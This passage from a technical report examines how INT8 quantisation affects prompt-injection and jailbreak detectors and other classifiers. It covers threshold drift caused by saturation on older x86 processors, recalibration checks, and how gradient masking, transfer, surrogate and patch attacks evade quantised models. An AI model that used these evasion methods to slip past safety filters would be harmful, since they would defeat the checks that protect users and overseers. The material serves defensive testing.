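| XGBoost with binned features (Khan and colleagues) | Windows PC, Core i5 | 3× and 1.42× faster | Measured, but not on a small device | None and 0.19 points of accuracy |
| Decision tree converted to C code (Kuznetsov and Arnesano) | ESP32-C3 microcontroller | 5.6 µs per verdict | Measured, without a full-precision timing | Checked on two inputs only |
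| LogicNets, 1-bit inputs and 2-bit activations (O'Cuill and colleagues) | FPGA for a network card | 6 ns per verdict | Estimated from synthesis and simulation | Unknown, no full-precision version |

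## Checking the alarm threshold on the processor that will run the model

An INT8 detector can perform almost as well as its full-precision version on one processor and fail completely on another. The 2026 model card *edge-guard*, by the developer orel12, compares the same INT8 file on two processors. The detector, also called edge-guard, is a language model with about 71 million weights, trained to recognise prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). After training, orel12 converted it to INT8 with dynamic quantisation and kept the alarm threshold chosen to give the full-precision model a 1% false-positive rate.

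| Change from full precision | ARM processor | x86 processor without VNNI |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate at the old threshold | 1.1% | 100% |
| Average shift in score, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.0011 | 0.4273 |
| Change in PR-AUC | −0.0001 | −0.2421 |

ARM processors run most phones and small boards, while x86 processors run most PCs and servers. VNNI is a group of neural-network instructions found only on newer x86 processors. PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real.

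With a million benign inputs a day, the ARM machine would raise 11,000 false alarms, about 1,000 more than intended. The older x86 machine would raise a million and block every legitimate user. In an evasion test that used only malicious inputs, this fault could look like robustness, because a detector that flags everything also flags altered attacks.

Raising the threshold would not be enough to repair the detector. PR-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would have stayed the same if every score had risen equally. It fell, so some benign inputs now score above attacks they used to score below. Quantising again with 7-bit weights removed the problem entirely, according to orel12.

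These are orel12's own measurements, and orel12 advises against deploying the model as it stands, for a reason unrelated to quantisation. At the threshold meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate, the model flagged 35.1% of 433 benign prompts containing words such as "ignore" and "pretend".

### How a sum saturates

A quantised layer adds up its integer products in 32 bits, but older x86 processors do the first addition in 16. Intel's *Nuances of int8 Computations* sets out the steps. One instruction multiplies two unsigned 8-bit activations by two signed 8-bit weights and adds the two products into a 16-bit number. Two further instructions combine these sums in 32 bits. Only the first step can go wrong, because a signed 16-bit number cannot exceed 32,767, while the two products can reach

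255 × 127 + 255 × 127 = 64,770

The processor then stores 32,767 and reports no error. This is called saturation. Processors with VNNI avoid it by adding four products at a time directly in 32 bits.

Saturation can occur even when activations are close to zero. If a layer's activations centre on zero, the zero-point is about 128. Suppose two activations just above zero are stored as 130, and each is multiplied by a weight of 127. The products add up to 33,020, which exceeds the limit of 32,767, so the processor keeps 32,767 instead. The software later subtracts the part that comes from the zero-point, 2 × 128 × 127 = 32,512. The correct answer is 508, but the processor gets 32,767 − 32,512 = 255. With the largest possible activations, stored as 255, the correct answer is 32,258, but the processor still gets 255, so a weak signal and a strong one give the same result.

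This is probably why OpenVINO's *Saturation (overflow) Issue Workaround*, a guide to Intel's software for running models, says the problem is typical of networks without ReLU. The ReLU function sets negative activations to zero, so the zero-point can be 0 and small activations stay small when stored. Transformers such as edge-guard usually use other functions.

The way orel12 rounded the weights also made saturation more likely, because each channel had its own step size. Separate step sizes normally improve accuracy. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1.27, but the largest in one channel is 0.3. With a shared step of 0.01, that channel's largest stored weight is 30, and two products can reach only 2 × 255 × 30 = 15,300. With its own step, the channel uses the full range up to 127 and can saturate.

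### Seven-bit weights and other remedies

The documentation for ONNX Runtime, the software that orel12 used, confirms the cause. ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models* states that the 16-bit sum can saturate on x86 processors with AVX2 or AVX-512, two older sets of instructions, but not on ARM or on x86 with VNNI. The remedy is a setting called reduce_range, which limits weights to 7 bits, from −64 to 63. The largest magnitude is then

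2 × 255 × 64 = 32,640

which fits with 127 to spare. The cost is a step about twice as large. ONNX Runtime adds that engineers will generally need this setting on AVX2 and AVX-512 machines if each channel has its own step.

Storing the weights as unsigned numbers also avoids saturation. ONNX Runtime's *x86/64 U8S8 Gemm Precision Fix* added an option, off by default, that converts the weights to unsigned numbers when the processor lacks VNNI and a weight lies outside −64 to 63. Intel describes a third way, widening the numbers to 16 bits before multiplying, which gives exact results at half the speed. An engineer who quantised the detector for speed may therefore prefer 7-bit weights.

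According to ONNX Runtime, saturation generally makes little difference to the final result, and OpenVINO's *Model Accuracy* supports this. A BERT text classifier lost 0.11 percentage points of accuracy in INT8 on an AVX2 processor, where saturation was possible, and 1.15 points on one with VNNI. OpenVINO's quantisation tool has used 7-bit weights in the first layer by default, which may have helped. But edge-guard is not the only failure. Intel support staff blamed saturation when a user's quantised model gave wrong results on older processors and correct ones from the 11th generation onwards.

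Problems can also occur on newer processors. ONNX Runtime's *Fix MLAS qgemm dispatch and kernel regressions in quantized conv tests* corrected INT8 routines for certain processors with VNNI or the newer AMX instructions. Updating ONNX Runtime can therefore change a detector's scores even if the model file and processor stay the same.

### Four checks, in order

The engineer first runs the same few thousand inputs through the full-precision and INT8 versions and compares their scores. The INT8 version runs on the target processor, in the software that will be used in deployment. The full-precision scores can usually come from another machine. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), ran full-precision image classifiers on 75 platforms and got up to 26 different sets of output scores for the same model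 and input, but the predicted label rarely changed.

Both versions must also receive the same text. marklkelly's *bert-tiny-injection-detector* describes a filter that keeps the first 63 and last 63 tokens of a long prompt, whereas the usual library function keeps only the beginning. Using a different truncation method for each version would produce score differences unrelated to rounding. Dingeto's *Training a 22MB Prompt Injection Classifier* requires this comparison of the two versions before any further benchmarking, because INT8 can corrupt a model's outputs without any error message.

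If the scores differ a lot, the engineer can run the same INT8 file on an ARM or VNNI machine. Good scores on that machine and bad ones on the target processor suggest saturation. OpenVINO's main sign of saturation, an accuracy gap of more than 1% between two such machines, is too coarse for a detector. On a test set that is half benign, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% lowers accuracy by only 0.45 points but multiplies the false alarms by ten. If the cause is still unclear, the engineer can use ONNX Runtime's tools to compare activations layer by layer and leave the layers that differ most in full precision.

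The second check counts changed decisions at the old threshold, separately for benign and malicious inputs. Totals can hide changes that cancel out. If false alarms among 10,000 benign inputs rise from 100 to 110, rounding may have added 10, or it may have added 60 and removed 50. In the second case, it has moved many more scores across the threshold.

The third is to reset the threshold, after fixing any saturation. The engineer scores benign inputs not used in training on the target processor and sorts the scores. With 10,000 inputs and a target of 1%, the new threshold is the 101st highest score, which leaves exactly 100 inputs above it if there are no ties. On new inputs of the same kind, the false-alarm rate will usually fall between 0.8% and 1.2%, so edge-guard's 1.1% on ARM may be due to chance. For a target of 0.1%, the same sample size gives a range of roughly 0.04% to 0.16%, which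 is too wide for many uses. A second benign set can confirm the result.

The benign inputs should come from the traffic the detector will see, as marklkelly advises, and should include difficult cases such as edge-guard's trigger words. The same threshold must then apply to all the test data. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's benchmark of prompt filters, criticises evaluations that tune a separate threshold for each dataset, which a deployed filter cannot do.

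Because attacks are rare, many alarms can be false even when the threshold is set correctly. marklkelly estimates that if 2% of prompts are attacks and the false-positive rate is 1%, about one block in three affects a legitimate user.

The last check measures detection again, with each version's threshold set to give the same false-positive rate. Suppose the full-precision detector catches 95% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. At the same threshold, the INT8 version catches 96% but has a false-positive rate of 2%. When its threshold is reset to bring that rate back to 1%, it catches 92%, three points less than the full-precision detector.

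Raising the threshold to avoid a false alarm can make a filter miss most attacks. In *Iniz Agent Guard*, CH3NDev recommends a threshold of 0.25 to 0.30 for an INT8 filter that gives the harmless request "Summarize this quarterly report in three bullet points" a score of 0.648. Letting that request through would require a threshold above 0.648, but the filter catches only 39% of attacks even at 0.6.

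This last check should include kinds of attack that were absent from the detector's training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, edge-guard caught 99.5% of attacks when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When orel12 retrained it with a different dataset held out each time, it caught an average of 61.7% of attacks in the held-out datasets and 16.0% in the hardest one. An engineer who tests only on familiar datasets could miss a drop in detection that rounding causes only on unfamiliar attacks.

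### Model cards that report almost no loss

Several developers of prompt-injection filters publish INT8 versions with little or no reported loss. All their figures are self-reported, like orel12's.

Sheltron gives the fullest comparison, for a filter with 68 million weights. On public data, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.9623 in full precision and 0.9625 in INT8. Judging by the file size, about a quarter of the weights stayed in full precision, which may have helped. On Sheltron's internal data, the INT8 version missed 0.45% of attacks, compared with 0.91% for the original. Rounding is unlikely to explain so large an improvement, so something else in the test may have changed. Sheltron does not name the processor.

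Sheltron also supplies a separate calibration for each file, but this does not remove the need for a new threshold. The calibration divides the model's raw score by a constant, called a temperature, before converting it to a probability. A raw score of zero becomes 0.5 whatever the temperature, so at Sheltron's default threshold of 0.5 the calibration changes no decisions.

CH3NDev does name the hardware, an Intel laptop processor with a separate neural-network unit. Across 40 inputs, the INT8 injection scores differed from full precision by at most 0.045, and the recommended action never changed. But if rounding changed 7% of all actions, a sample of 40 would still show no change about one time in twenty. To rule out a change rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, a test would need about 3,000 inputs with no changes. The filter can also run on the ordinary processor, where the threshold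 needs a separate check.

Other cards do not compare the two versions. hlynai's *Prompt Injection Detector* has a fixed threshold of 0.45, and its card claims that the INT8 file runs well on standard processors. The only one it names is Apple's M1, an ARM design, so a good result there could not rule out saturation on older x86 machines. The card also omits the false-positive rate, but its precision, recall and accuracy imply a rate of about 2.4%, or 24,000 false alarms per million benign inputs.

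Like edge-guard, HikmaAI's INT8 filter is a DeBERTa model with dynamic quantisation, made for ONNX Runtime. Its recommended threshold is 0.85. HikmaAI exported it with a setting for AVX-512 processors that have VNNI, but the export tool also has settings for AVX2 and for AVX-512 without VNNI, according to Hugging Face's *optimum-onnx documentation*. The model card gives file sizes and estimated running times but no INT8 detection figures, so anyone running the filter on an older server would have to test whether it saturates.

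## How rounding changes an attacker's task

Some studies find quantised models harder to fool than their full-precision originals, and others find them easier to fool. Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies differ in how many bits the model keeps, whether it rounds its activations, and whether the attack had a usable gradient.

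### Small changes can vanish or grow

If the step size is 0.01, an attacker who moves an activation from 0.371 to 0.374 has no effect, because both values round to 0.37. Moving it from 0.374 to 0.376 is a smaller change, but it raises the rounded value from 0.37 to 0.38, an increase five times as large as the attacker's.

These cases tend to cancel out over many activations. If the values are spread evenly between grid points, a change of 0.003 crosses a rounding boundary 30% of the time and then counts as 0.01, so the average change is still 0.003. Rounding has little effect on large changes because it moves the values before and after the change by at most half a step each, so a change of ten steps ends up between nine and eleven. Rounding therefore matters to the attacker mainly when the step is about as large as the change, which is far more likely at 2 or 3 bits than at 8.

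Measurements at 8 bits fit this. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, attacked small neural networks that infer from brain signals which movement a person is imagining. At one PGD budget, accuracy fell from about 57.4% to 22.83% for the full-precision version of their main network, 22.57% for the version quantised after training, and 22.52% for the quantisation-aware version. The gradients of the original and quantised networks had a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means identical directions. The study covers only two small networks and one dataset, and the attacks ran on simulated INT8. In a check on real hardware, the simulated and native versions gave the same prediction for 95% to 98% of inputs.

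### Growth through the layers

A tiny change to the input may grow large by the last layer. If each layer multiplies it by 1.5, ten layers multiply it by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A change of 0.003 then becomes about 0.17, or 17 rounding steps of 0.01.

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, used this error amplification to explain why their quantised image classifiers were easier to fool. They describe it with the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a network f made of layers φ₁ to φ_L,

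Lip(f) ≤ Lip(φ₁) · Lip(φ₂) · … · Lip(φ_L)

The product of the layers' largest stretch factors is an upper limit on how much the network can amplify a change to its input. A change reaches that limit only if it points in the most stretched direction at every layer. A random change rarely does, but an attacker who follows the gradient gets closer to the limit.

To see what rounding adds, Lin and colleagues took 128 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and attacked them with budgets from 1 to 8 on the 0 to 255 colour scale. They then compared the first layer's activations for the original image, A, with those for the attacked one, A′:

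D = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

Rounding the activations to 3 bits reduced this distance at small budgets and increased it at budgets above about 3. In a second network, the distance grew from layer to layer, and it grew more when the activations had fewer bits.

Amplification happens in the full-precision network too, so the difference between the two versions must arise because the coarse grid makes amplification worse. These networks limit activations to the range from 0 to 6, so a 3-bit step is about 0.86, some 36 times the INT8 step. An activation that crosses one boundary therefore jumps by a seventh of its range.

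Rounding the weights introduces an error even when nobody is attacking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) argues that this error also grows from layer to layer, and measures it by the Lipschitz constant of ΔW, the difference between the rounded and original weights. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) points out that an engineer can calculate this constant from the weights alone. Both papers treat a value below 1 as a small loss, which seems too lenient, because at 0.9 rounding could still add an error nearly as large as the layer's input.

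### Defensive Quantization

Lin and colleagues' remedy is to train the network so that no layer stretches its input much. They add a penalty to the usual training loss L_CE:

L = L_CE + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

W is a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When WᵀW equals I, the layer preserves the length of every input. Suppose a layer multiplies one input by 1.5 and leaves another unchanged. Then WᵀW has 2.25 and 1 on its diagonal, and the squared term is (2.25 − 1)² ≈ 1.56. Training lowers this term by pulling the 1.5 towards 1.

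The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after an FGSM attack with a budget of 8. The bit-widths are those of the activations, which Lin and colleagues rounded.

| Training and test | Full precision | 1 bit | 3 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered images | 94.8% | 42.0% | 92.8% | 94.7% |
| Ordinary, attacked images | 39.3% | 9.0% | 14.1% | 30.2% |
| With penalty (β = 0.001), unaltered images | 95.9% | 95.8% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
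| With penalty (β = 0.001), attacked images | 49.1% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 51.8% |

With ordinary training, the 5-bit network matches the original on unaltered images but loses 9.1 points under attack, so testing only on unaltered images would not reveal this loss. With the penalty, the quantised networks outperform the original, but most of the gain comes from the penalty, which adds 9.8 points in full precision. Rounding adds at most another 2.7.

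The gain nearly disappears against a stronger attack. Under PGD with the same budget, accuracy rose only from 1% to 4%, and at a budget of 16 it was zero with or without the method. Lin and colleagues also tested attacks transferred from a separately trained network. On CIFAR-10, their method lowered accuracy against transferred PGD images from 64% to 50% at a budget of 8, which contradicts their claim that it consistently helped. On a dataset of house numbers, accuracy rose from 58% to 60%.

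Defensive Quantization is now mostly of historical interest as a standalone defence, but it raised accuracy under PGD from 43% to 50% in networks that were also trained on attacked images. The order in which to combine robust training and quantisation is covered later.

### Gradient masking

Rounding can also make a detector look more robust than it is by removing the gradient that some attacks follow. Suppose a detector rounds a single feature x to the nearest whole number, uses the result as its score, and raises an alarm above 1.5. A malicious input at x = 2.1 scores 2. Lowering x to 1.4 reduces the score to 1, which evades the detector. But a tiny change to 2.1 leaves the score at 2, so the gradient is zero. FGSM therefore doesn't change the input, and PGD fails too, however many steps it takes. The test then records that the detector withstood the attack, even though an input 0.7 away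 would have evaded it.

This is gradient masking, and *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that it gives heavily quantised networks a false sense of security.

The attacker can often avoid the problem by using the straight-through estimator from training. It sets the gradient in the example to 1, so FGSM with a budget of 0.8 moves x to 1.3, which passes.

The same steps can also affect attacks that use only scores. A common method estimates the gradient by moving x up and down by a small amount h and dividing the difference in score by 2h. At x = 2.1 with h = 0.001, both moves give a score of 2, so the estimate is zero. At x = 1.5005, one move gives 1 and the other gives 2, so the estimate is 500, although the slope without rounding is 1. A larger h smooths over the steps. With h = 0.7 at x = 2.1, the scores are 3 and 1, and the estimate is about 1.4.

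Masking can also occur without any steps, when a model's raw scores are very large. A classifier turns its raw score z into a probability p, and the gradient of the loss contains the factor 1 − p. This factor is about 0.007 at z = 5 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at z = 20, where 32-bit arithmetic can round p to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it still works when the gradient is tiny but not when it is zero.

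### Why binarised networks looked robust

Large raw scores probably explain one of the earliest results favourable to rounding. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) rounded weights and activations to −1 or 1 and tested the networks on MNIST handwritten digits. When an FGSM attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, their largest binarised network kept 78% accuracy, compared with 17% for the full-precision network.

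Galloway and colleagues also trained a binarised network with one extra number per hidden layer, which scales down the activations. This network was just as binary as the plain binarised one and more accurate on unaltered digits, but its accuracy under the same attack was 16%. The raw scores of a smaller network without the scaling were about four times as large as normal. When they attacked through a surrogate model, the ranking reversed, with the full-precision network keeping 73% accuracy and the plain binarised one 39%.

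Another of their networks drew some of its weights at random on each run, so an iterative attack faced a slightly different model at each step. The network kept 71% accuracy after 100 iterations of a strong attack but only 38% after 1,000. The randomness slowed the attack, but a detector that rounds to a fixed grid would not have this protection.

*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) compared five attacks on the same networks. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. BIM is an earlier form of PGD, and Carlini-Wagner is a gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful change instead of keeping to a budget. SPSA and ZOO use only the model's output scores.

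| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights and activations | 2-bit weights and activations | 1-bit weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 66% | 19% | 11% |
| BIM | 7% | 66% | 6% | 7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3% | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| SPSA | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 56% | 83% | 0% |

The 2-bit network looks almost immune to ZOO, because its accuracy under that attack stays close to the 87% it scores on unaltered images, but SPSA fooled it every time. ZOO changes one pixel value at a time by a tiny amount, so it gets the useless estimates described above. SPSA changes all the pixel values at once, which suits noisy functions better. The last column supports this explanation, since with rounded weights and ordinary activations the score has no steps and the apparent robustness disappears.

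The fully binarised network may be slightly robust in its own right. It kept 16% accuracy under SPSA at the same budget as FGSM, and successful Carlini-Wagner attacks had to change images about a third more than on the full-precision network. But it was the least accurate, scoring 79% on unaltered images compared with 89%.

Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, did find an effect from rounding weights alone. On MNIST, extra bits helped at very small FGSM budgets, while above a budget of about 0.01 the networks with fewer bits did better. They suggest that coarse weights stop a network from drawing its decision boundary tightly around the training data, so an attacker has further to go. For q-bit weights and n input features, they estimate the average distance to the boundary as

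1 / (2^(q + ½) · n^(3/2))

Each extra bit of weight precision halves the formula's estimate of the smallest perturbation an attack needs. For 8-bit weights and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the estimate is about 10⁻⁷, far less than real attacks need, because the formula assumes that training divides the input space as finely as the weights allow. Gorsline and colleagues treat this estimate as a worst case. They tested only FGSM and mention gradient masking as a possible reason for some of their results, so Bernhard and colleagues' results with stronger attacks are stronger evidence.

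Bernhard and colleagues also found that attacks transferred poorly between networks with different bit-widths. They attribute this to the networks' gradients, which were nearly at right angles, and to rounding, which may map the original and altered values to the same grid point. However, they trained each network separately, and separately trained full-precision networks can also have quite different gradients. Rehman and Shafique quantised a finished network to 8 bits and found that the gradients were nearly identical before and after. Because the two studies differ in both bit-width and training, comparing them does not show which of these caused the difference in gradients.

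*Securing LLMs in the Wild* claims that transfer attacks often work better on quantised targets than on full-precision ones. Galloway and colleagues' MNIST result fits that claim. Bernhard and colleagues found the opposite, and Rehman and Shafique found almost no difference.

### The ImageNet benchmark

*RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested far more models, using ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The models covered four network designs, three methods of quantisation-aware training and bit-widths from 2 to 8. They were tested against attacks and 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as fog, blur and sensor noise. The results below are for one network, ResNet18, quantised with a method that learns its step sizes.

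| Bits | Unaltered images | PGD, budget 0.5/255 | Every attack at its small budget | Natural corruption, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.97% | 33.01% | 3.73% | 26.42% |
| 4 | 70.52% | 21.27% | 1.78% | 30.95% |
| 8 | 71.31% | 16.21% | 1.36% | 31.70% |
| 32 | 71.06% | 13.96% | 1.30% | 32.78% |

In the fourth column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands every attack in the set. The 2-bit network's lead is 19 points under PGD but only 2.4 points by this measure. The PGD column seems to support Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that quantisation defends against attacks to a certain extent, but masking could explain part of the difference between the two leads. The same quantisation method did well against FGSM and PGD but poorly against AutoAttack, as one would expect if the gradient was hard for the weaker attacks to use. The comparison does not prove masking, because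 the set also includes attacks with other kinds of budget.

The budget is also unrealistically small. It allows a change of half a colour level, and most such changes disappear when the attacker saves the picture as an ordinary 8-bit image file. At the medium and large budgets, accuracy was almost zero for all the networks, quantised or not.

With natural corruption, by contrast, fewer bits give lower accuracy. Fog does not depend on a gradient, so masking offers no protection from it, and it changes the pixels by far more than rounding can absorb. Coarse rounding therefore only harms the network. The 2-bit network was 5.1 points less accurate than the original on unaltered images and 6.4 points less accurate on corrupted ones.

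### Patches that survive rounding

An adversarial patch is a small, conspicuous pattern placed on an image. It can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so rounding is unlikely to absorb it. In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) made patches on full-precision networks and tested them on quantised ones. This attack never uses the quantised network's gradient, so gradient masking cannot stop it either.

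On CIFAR-10, a patch of 6 by 6 pixels, about 3.5% of the image, fooled a full-precision ResNet-20 in 87.2% of cases, the 8-bit version in 83.7% and the 2-bit version in 74.2%. Patches also worked on other network designs, and one made on ResNet-20 fooled a 2-bit VGG-19 in 70.2% of cases. At 2 bits, shifting a patch by 18 pixels or rotating it by 30 degrees lowered its success rate by only about three percentage points. When Guesmi and colleagues examined the first three layers, the patch still produced a bright spot in the activations at 2 bits.

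Quantisation helped more on ImageNet, where the patch's success rate against Inception v3 fell from 89.1% in full precision to 60.1% at 8 bits and 50.7% at 2 bits. Most of the drop comes at 8 bits, where rounding errors are smallest, so rounding is unlikely to be the main cause. Retraining might explain the drop on Inception, because the patch was made on the original network and the quantised one went through quantisation-aware training. It would not explain the similar drop on Swin-S, from 91.8% to 62.1%, because Guesmi and colleagues quantised that model after training. The study does not explain this. A follow-up, *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), reports that one type of patch still worked in 49.87% of cases at 2 bits, and attributes this to the patch not needing fine-grained gradients.

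### Traffic, files and text

Gradient masking should also occur in any detector that rounds its activations, because the rounding causes it regardless of what the inputs represent. Decision trees have no useful gradient even in full precision, yet Galloway and colleagues note that earlier surrogate attacks still defeated them. If a quantised traffic detector appears to survive an FGSM or PGD test, the result is therefore weak evidence of robustness until other attacks confirm it, as the next section discusses.

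Absorption should carry over to traffic features, but it may not help the defender. Suppose a detector stores the number of bytes in a flow as INT8 over a range from 0 to 10 million, so that each step is about 39,000 bytes. Flows of 5,000 and 15,000 bytes both round to zero. The attacker gains nothing by padding one to the size of the other, but the detector can't distinguish them either. An attacker who wants to change the stored value can send another 40,000 bytes, since nothing requires the change to be small.

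Rounding can absorb even less of a change to file bytes or text tokens. A neural network that reads them looks up each one in a table of vectors, and replacing one token with another usually shifts many entries of the vector by many INT8 steps. Padding at the end of a file or a misleading sentence in a prompt is more like a patch than like a faint change to every pixel. The patch results suggest that such edits would survive quantisation, but this needs testing on real files and prompts. Clipping in static quantisation might also weaken the edit itself, as well as the signs of the attack.

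Amplification is the hardest of these effects to predict. A small traffic classifier has few layers, and three layers that each have a gain of 1.5 multiply a change by only 3.4. Prompt filters are deeper, but transformers rescale their activations at every layer, so a constant gain per layer probably describes them poorly. An engineer can measure amplification by running original and altered inputs through both versions of the detector and computing Lin and colleagues' distance D after each layer. If D grows faster in the quantised version, rounding is adding to the attacker's change.

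## Testing whether a quantised model resists evasion

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tested small image classifiers of the kind that run on microcontrollers. They rounded weights and activations to 8 or 16 bits after training and ran ten attacks. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the 8-bit (INT8) model was 87.5% accurate, compared with 88.3% for the full-precision model. Under a direct attack, built on the model being tested, the INT8 model kept 82.3% accuracy, compared with 6.1% for the full-precision model. But the INT8 model's accuracy fell to 29.9% on images made by running the same attack on the full-precision model.

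Square is a score-based attack that adds a random square of colour changes to the image and keeps the change if the model's scores get worse. Both runs limited colour changes to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 4 levels out of 255. So for at least 52% of the images, an evading version existed within this limit, but the direct attack failed to find it.

### What the other attacks found

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under several of the attacks Costa and Pinto used. DeepFool is a gradient attack that searches for the nearest point at which the label changes. The Boundary attack is decision-based and starts from a heavily altered image, then works back towards the original. This version of Carlini-Wagner measures the size of a change by the largest difference in any single pixel value.

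| Attack | Model used to make the images | Full precision | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | The model under test | 6.1% | 82.3% |
| Square | Full precision | 6.1% | 29.9% |
| ZOO | The model under test | 24.7% | 87.5% |
| ZOO | Full precision | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| AutoAttack | Full precision | 7.1% | 9.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Full precision | 0.0% | 5.6% |
| DeepFool | Full precision | 6.6% | 78.4% |
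| Boundary | The model under test | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| Boundary | Full precision | 7.7% | 69.7% |

The INT8 model looks almost immune to evasion in some rows of the table and almost defenceless in others. At a budget of 0.004, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 9.8%, about a quarter of its accuracy under Square.

Costa and Pinto recognise that gradient masking affected some of their direct attacks, but they still conclude that INT8 models are generally more robust, partly because successful attacks had to change the image more. The Boundary attack's images were an average distance of 1.38 from the originals for the INT8 model and 0.19 for the full-precision model, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. The transfer results weaken this argument. The AutoAttack images were only 0.17 from the originals on average and fooled the INT8 model about nine times in ten, so evading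 images existed about eight times closer to the originals than those the Boundary attack found.

DeepFool and Boundary images probably transfer poorly because both attacks look for the smallest change that works, so their images end just past the point where the label changes. For example, an attack on a full-precision detector that raises an alarm above 0.50 might stop once it has lowered a malicious input's score to 0.49. If rounding adds 0.02 to that score, the INT8 detector raises an alarm at 0.51. DeepFool's images lost much of their effect even on the 16-bit model, which rounds far more finely than the INT8 model but still kept 46.1% accuracy. AutoAttack used most of its budget, so its images ended further from the decision boundary.

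Costa and Pinto instead attribute poor transfer partly to gradients that point in different directions. On CIFAR-10, they measured a cosine similarity of zero between the gradients of the full-precision model and those of both quantised versions. Two other results are hard to reconcile with this. Transferred AutoAttack images left the 16-bit model with 8.0% accuracy, and Rehman and Shafique measured a similarity of 0.998 at 8 bits. The zero may come from how Costa and Pinto converted the quantised models back to floating point to calculate the gradient.

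### A surrogate trained on labels

An outside attacker may not have the full-precision model. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate instead. They sent 50,000 images to the quantised target, recorded only its label for each, and trained a larger network to give the same labels. The CIFAR-10 surrogates gave the same label as the target on about 83% of images. The team then ran PGD and FGSM on the surrogate with a budget of 8/255 and passed 1,000 altered test images to the target. They did the same with a full-precision target.

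| Task and attack | INT8, unaltered | INT8, attacked | Full precision, unaltered | Full precision, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 85.3% | 38.0% | 84.8% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 85.3% | 50.0% | 84.8% | 51.1% |
| Person detection, PGD | 86.1% | 75.7% | 86.5% | 74.4% |
| Person detection, FGSM | 86.1% | 73.4% | 86.5% | 75.5% |

These figures do not support Huckelberry and colleagues' claim that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantised models. With 1,000 images, each CIFAR-10 percentage has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so a gap of 2.2 points may be due to chance. Under PGD on the person-detection task, the INT8 model did slightly better than the original. Huckelberry and colleagues attribute the small differences on that task to randomness in the attacks, and write that the CIFAR-10 images transfer equally well to both versions.

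Their claim rests on a comparison with Costa and Pinto's direct attacks. Square with the 0.015 budget lowered INT8 accuracy by 5.2 points and full-precision accuracy by 82.2, while the surrogate attack lowered them by 47.3 and 44.6. The surrogate attack was therefore much more effective than Square on INT8 and much less effective on full precision. But the surrogate attack had nearly the same effect on both versions, while Square's effect differed greatly. This suggests that quantisation makes the direct attack less effective, through gradient masking or something like it, rather than giving the model an extra weakness.

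Even that comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and attack budgets. Costa and Pinto's models started from 87.5% and 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the surrogate attack had about twice Square's budget. Huckelberry and colleagues also included only the direct attacks from the earlier study. If they had included its transfer attacks, AutoAttack would have looked much stronger than their own method on INT8, though unlike theirs it needs the full-precision model.

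The person-detection result matters here because most security detectors also choose between two classes. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that the attack was weaker on this task because a two-class model has a simpler decision boundary, with no neighbouring classes for an altered image to fall into. Costa and Pinto's results on the same task make this explanation unlikely, because AutoAttack images made on their full-precision model reduced the INT8 version's accuracy to 2.2% at a perturbation budget of 0.004.

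A poor surrogate is a better explanation. The person-detection surrogates classified only 70% to 72% of images correctly, compared with 85.6% for the target. They agreed with the target about 80% of the time, but two-class models guessing at random would agree half the time. If a tester trains a surrogate of a malware classifier and sees few evasions, the result may therefore show only that the surrogate was poor.

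An attacker with access to the device needed only half an hour to 3.4 hours to make the 50,000 queries on CIFAR-10, depending on the board, and could then alter any number of images without further queries. However, the attacker in this test had an unusual advantage because the queries came from the target's own training data.

### The case for some real resistance

Shrestha and Grossmann (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*, conclude that quantisation does offer limited protection. They trained networks at 1 to 16 bits on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacked each one directly in five ways, and repeated the tests three times on 1,000 images. The table shows results for two of the attacks on CIFAR-10. Distance is again measured between the original image and the altered image that fooled the network.

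| Version | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under Carlini-Wagner | Average distance, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0.111 |
| 1 bit | 13.7% | 0.0% | 0.822 |
| 4 bits | 29.2% | 0.0% | 0.249 |
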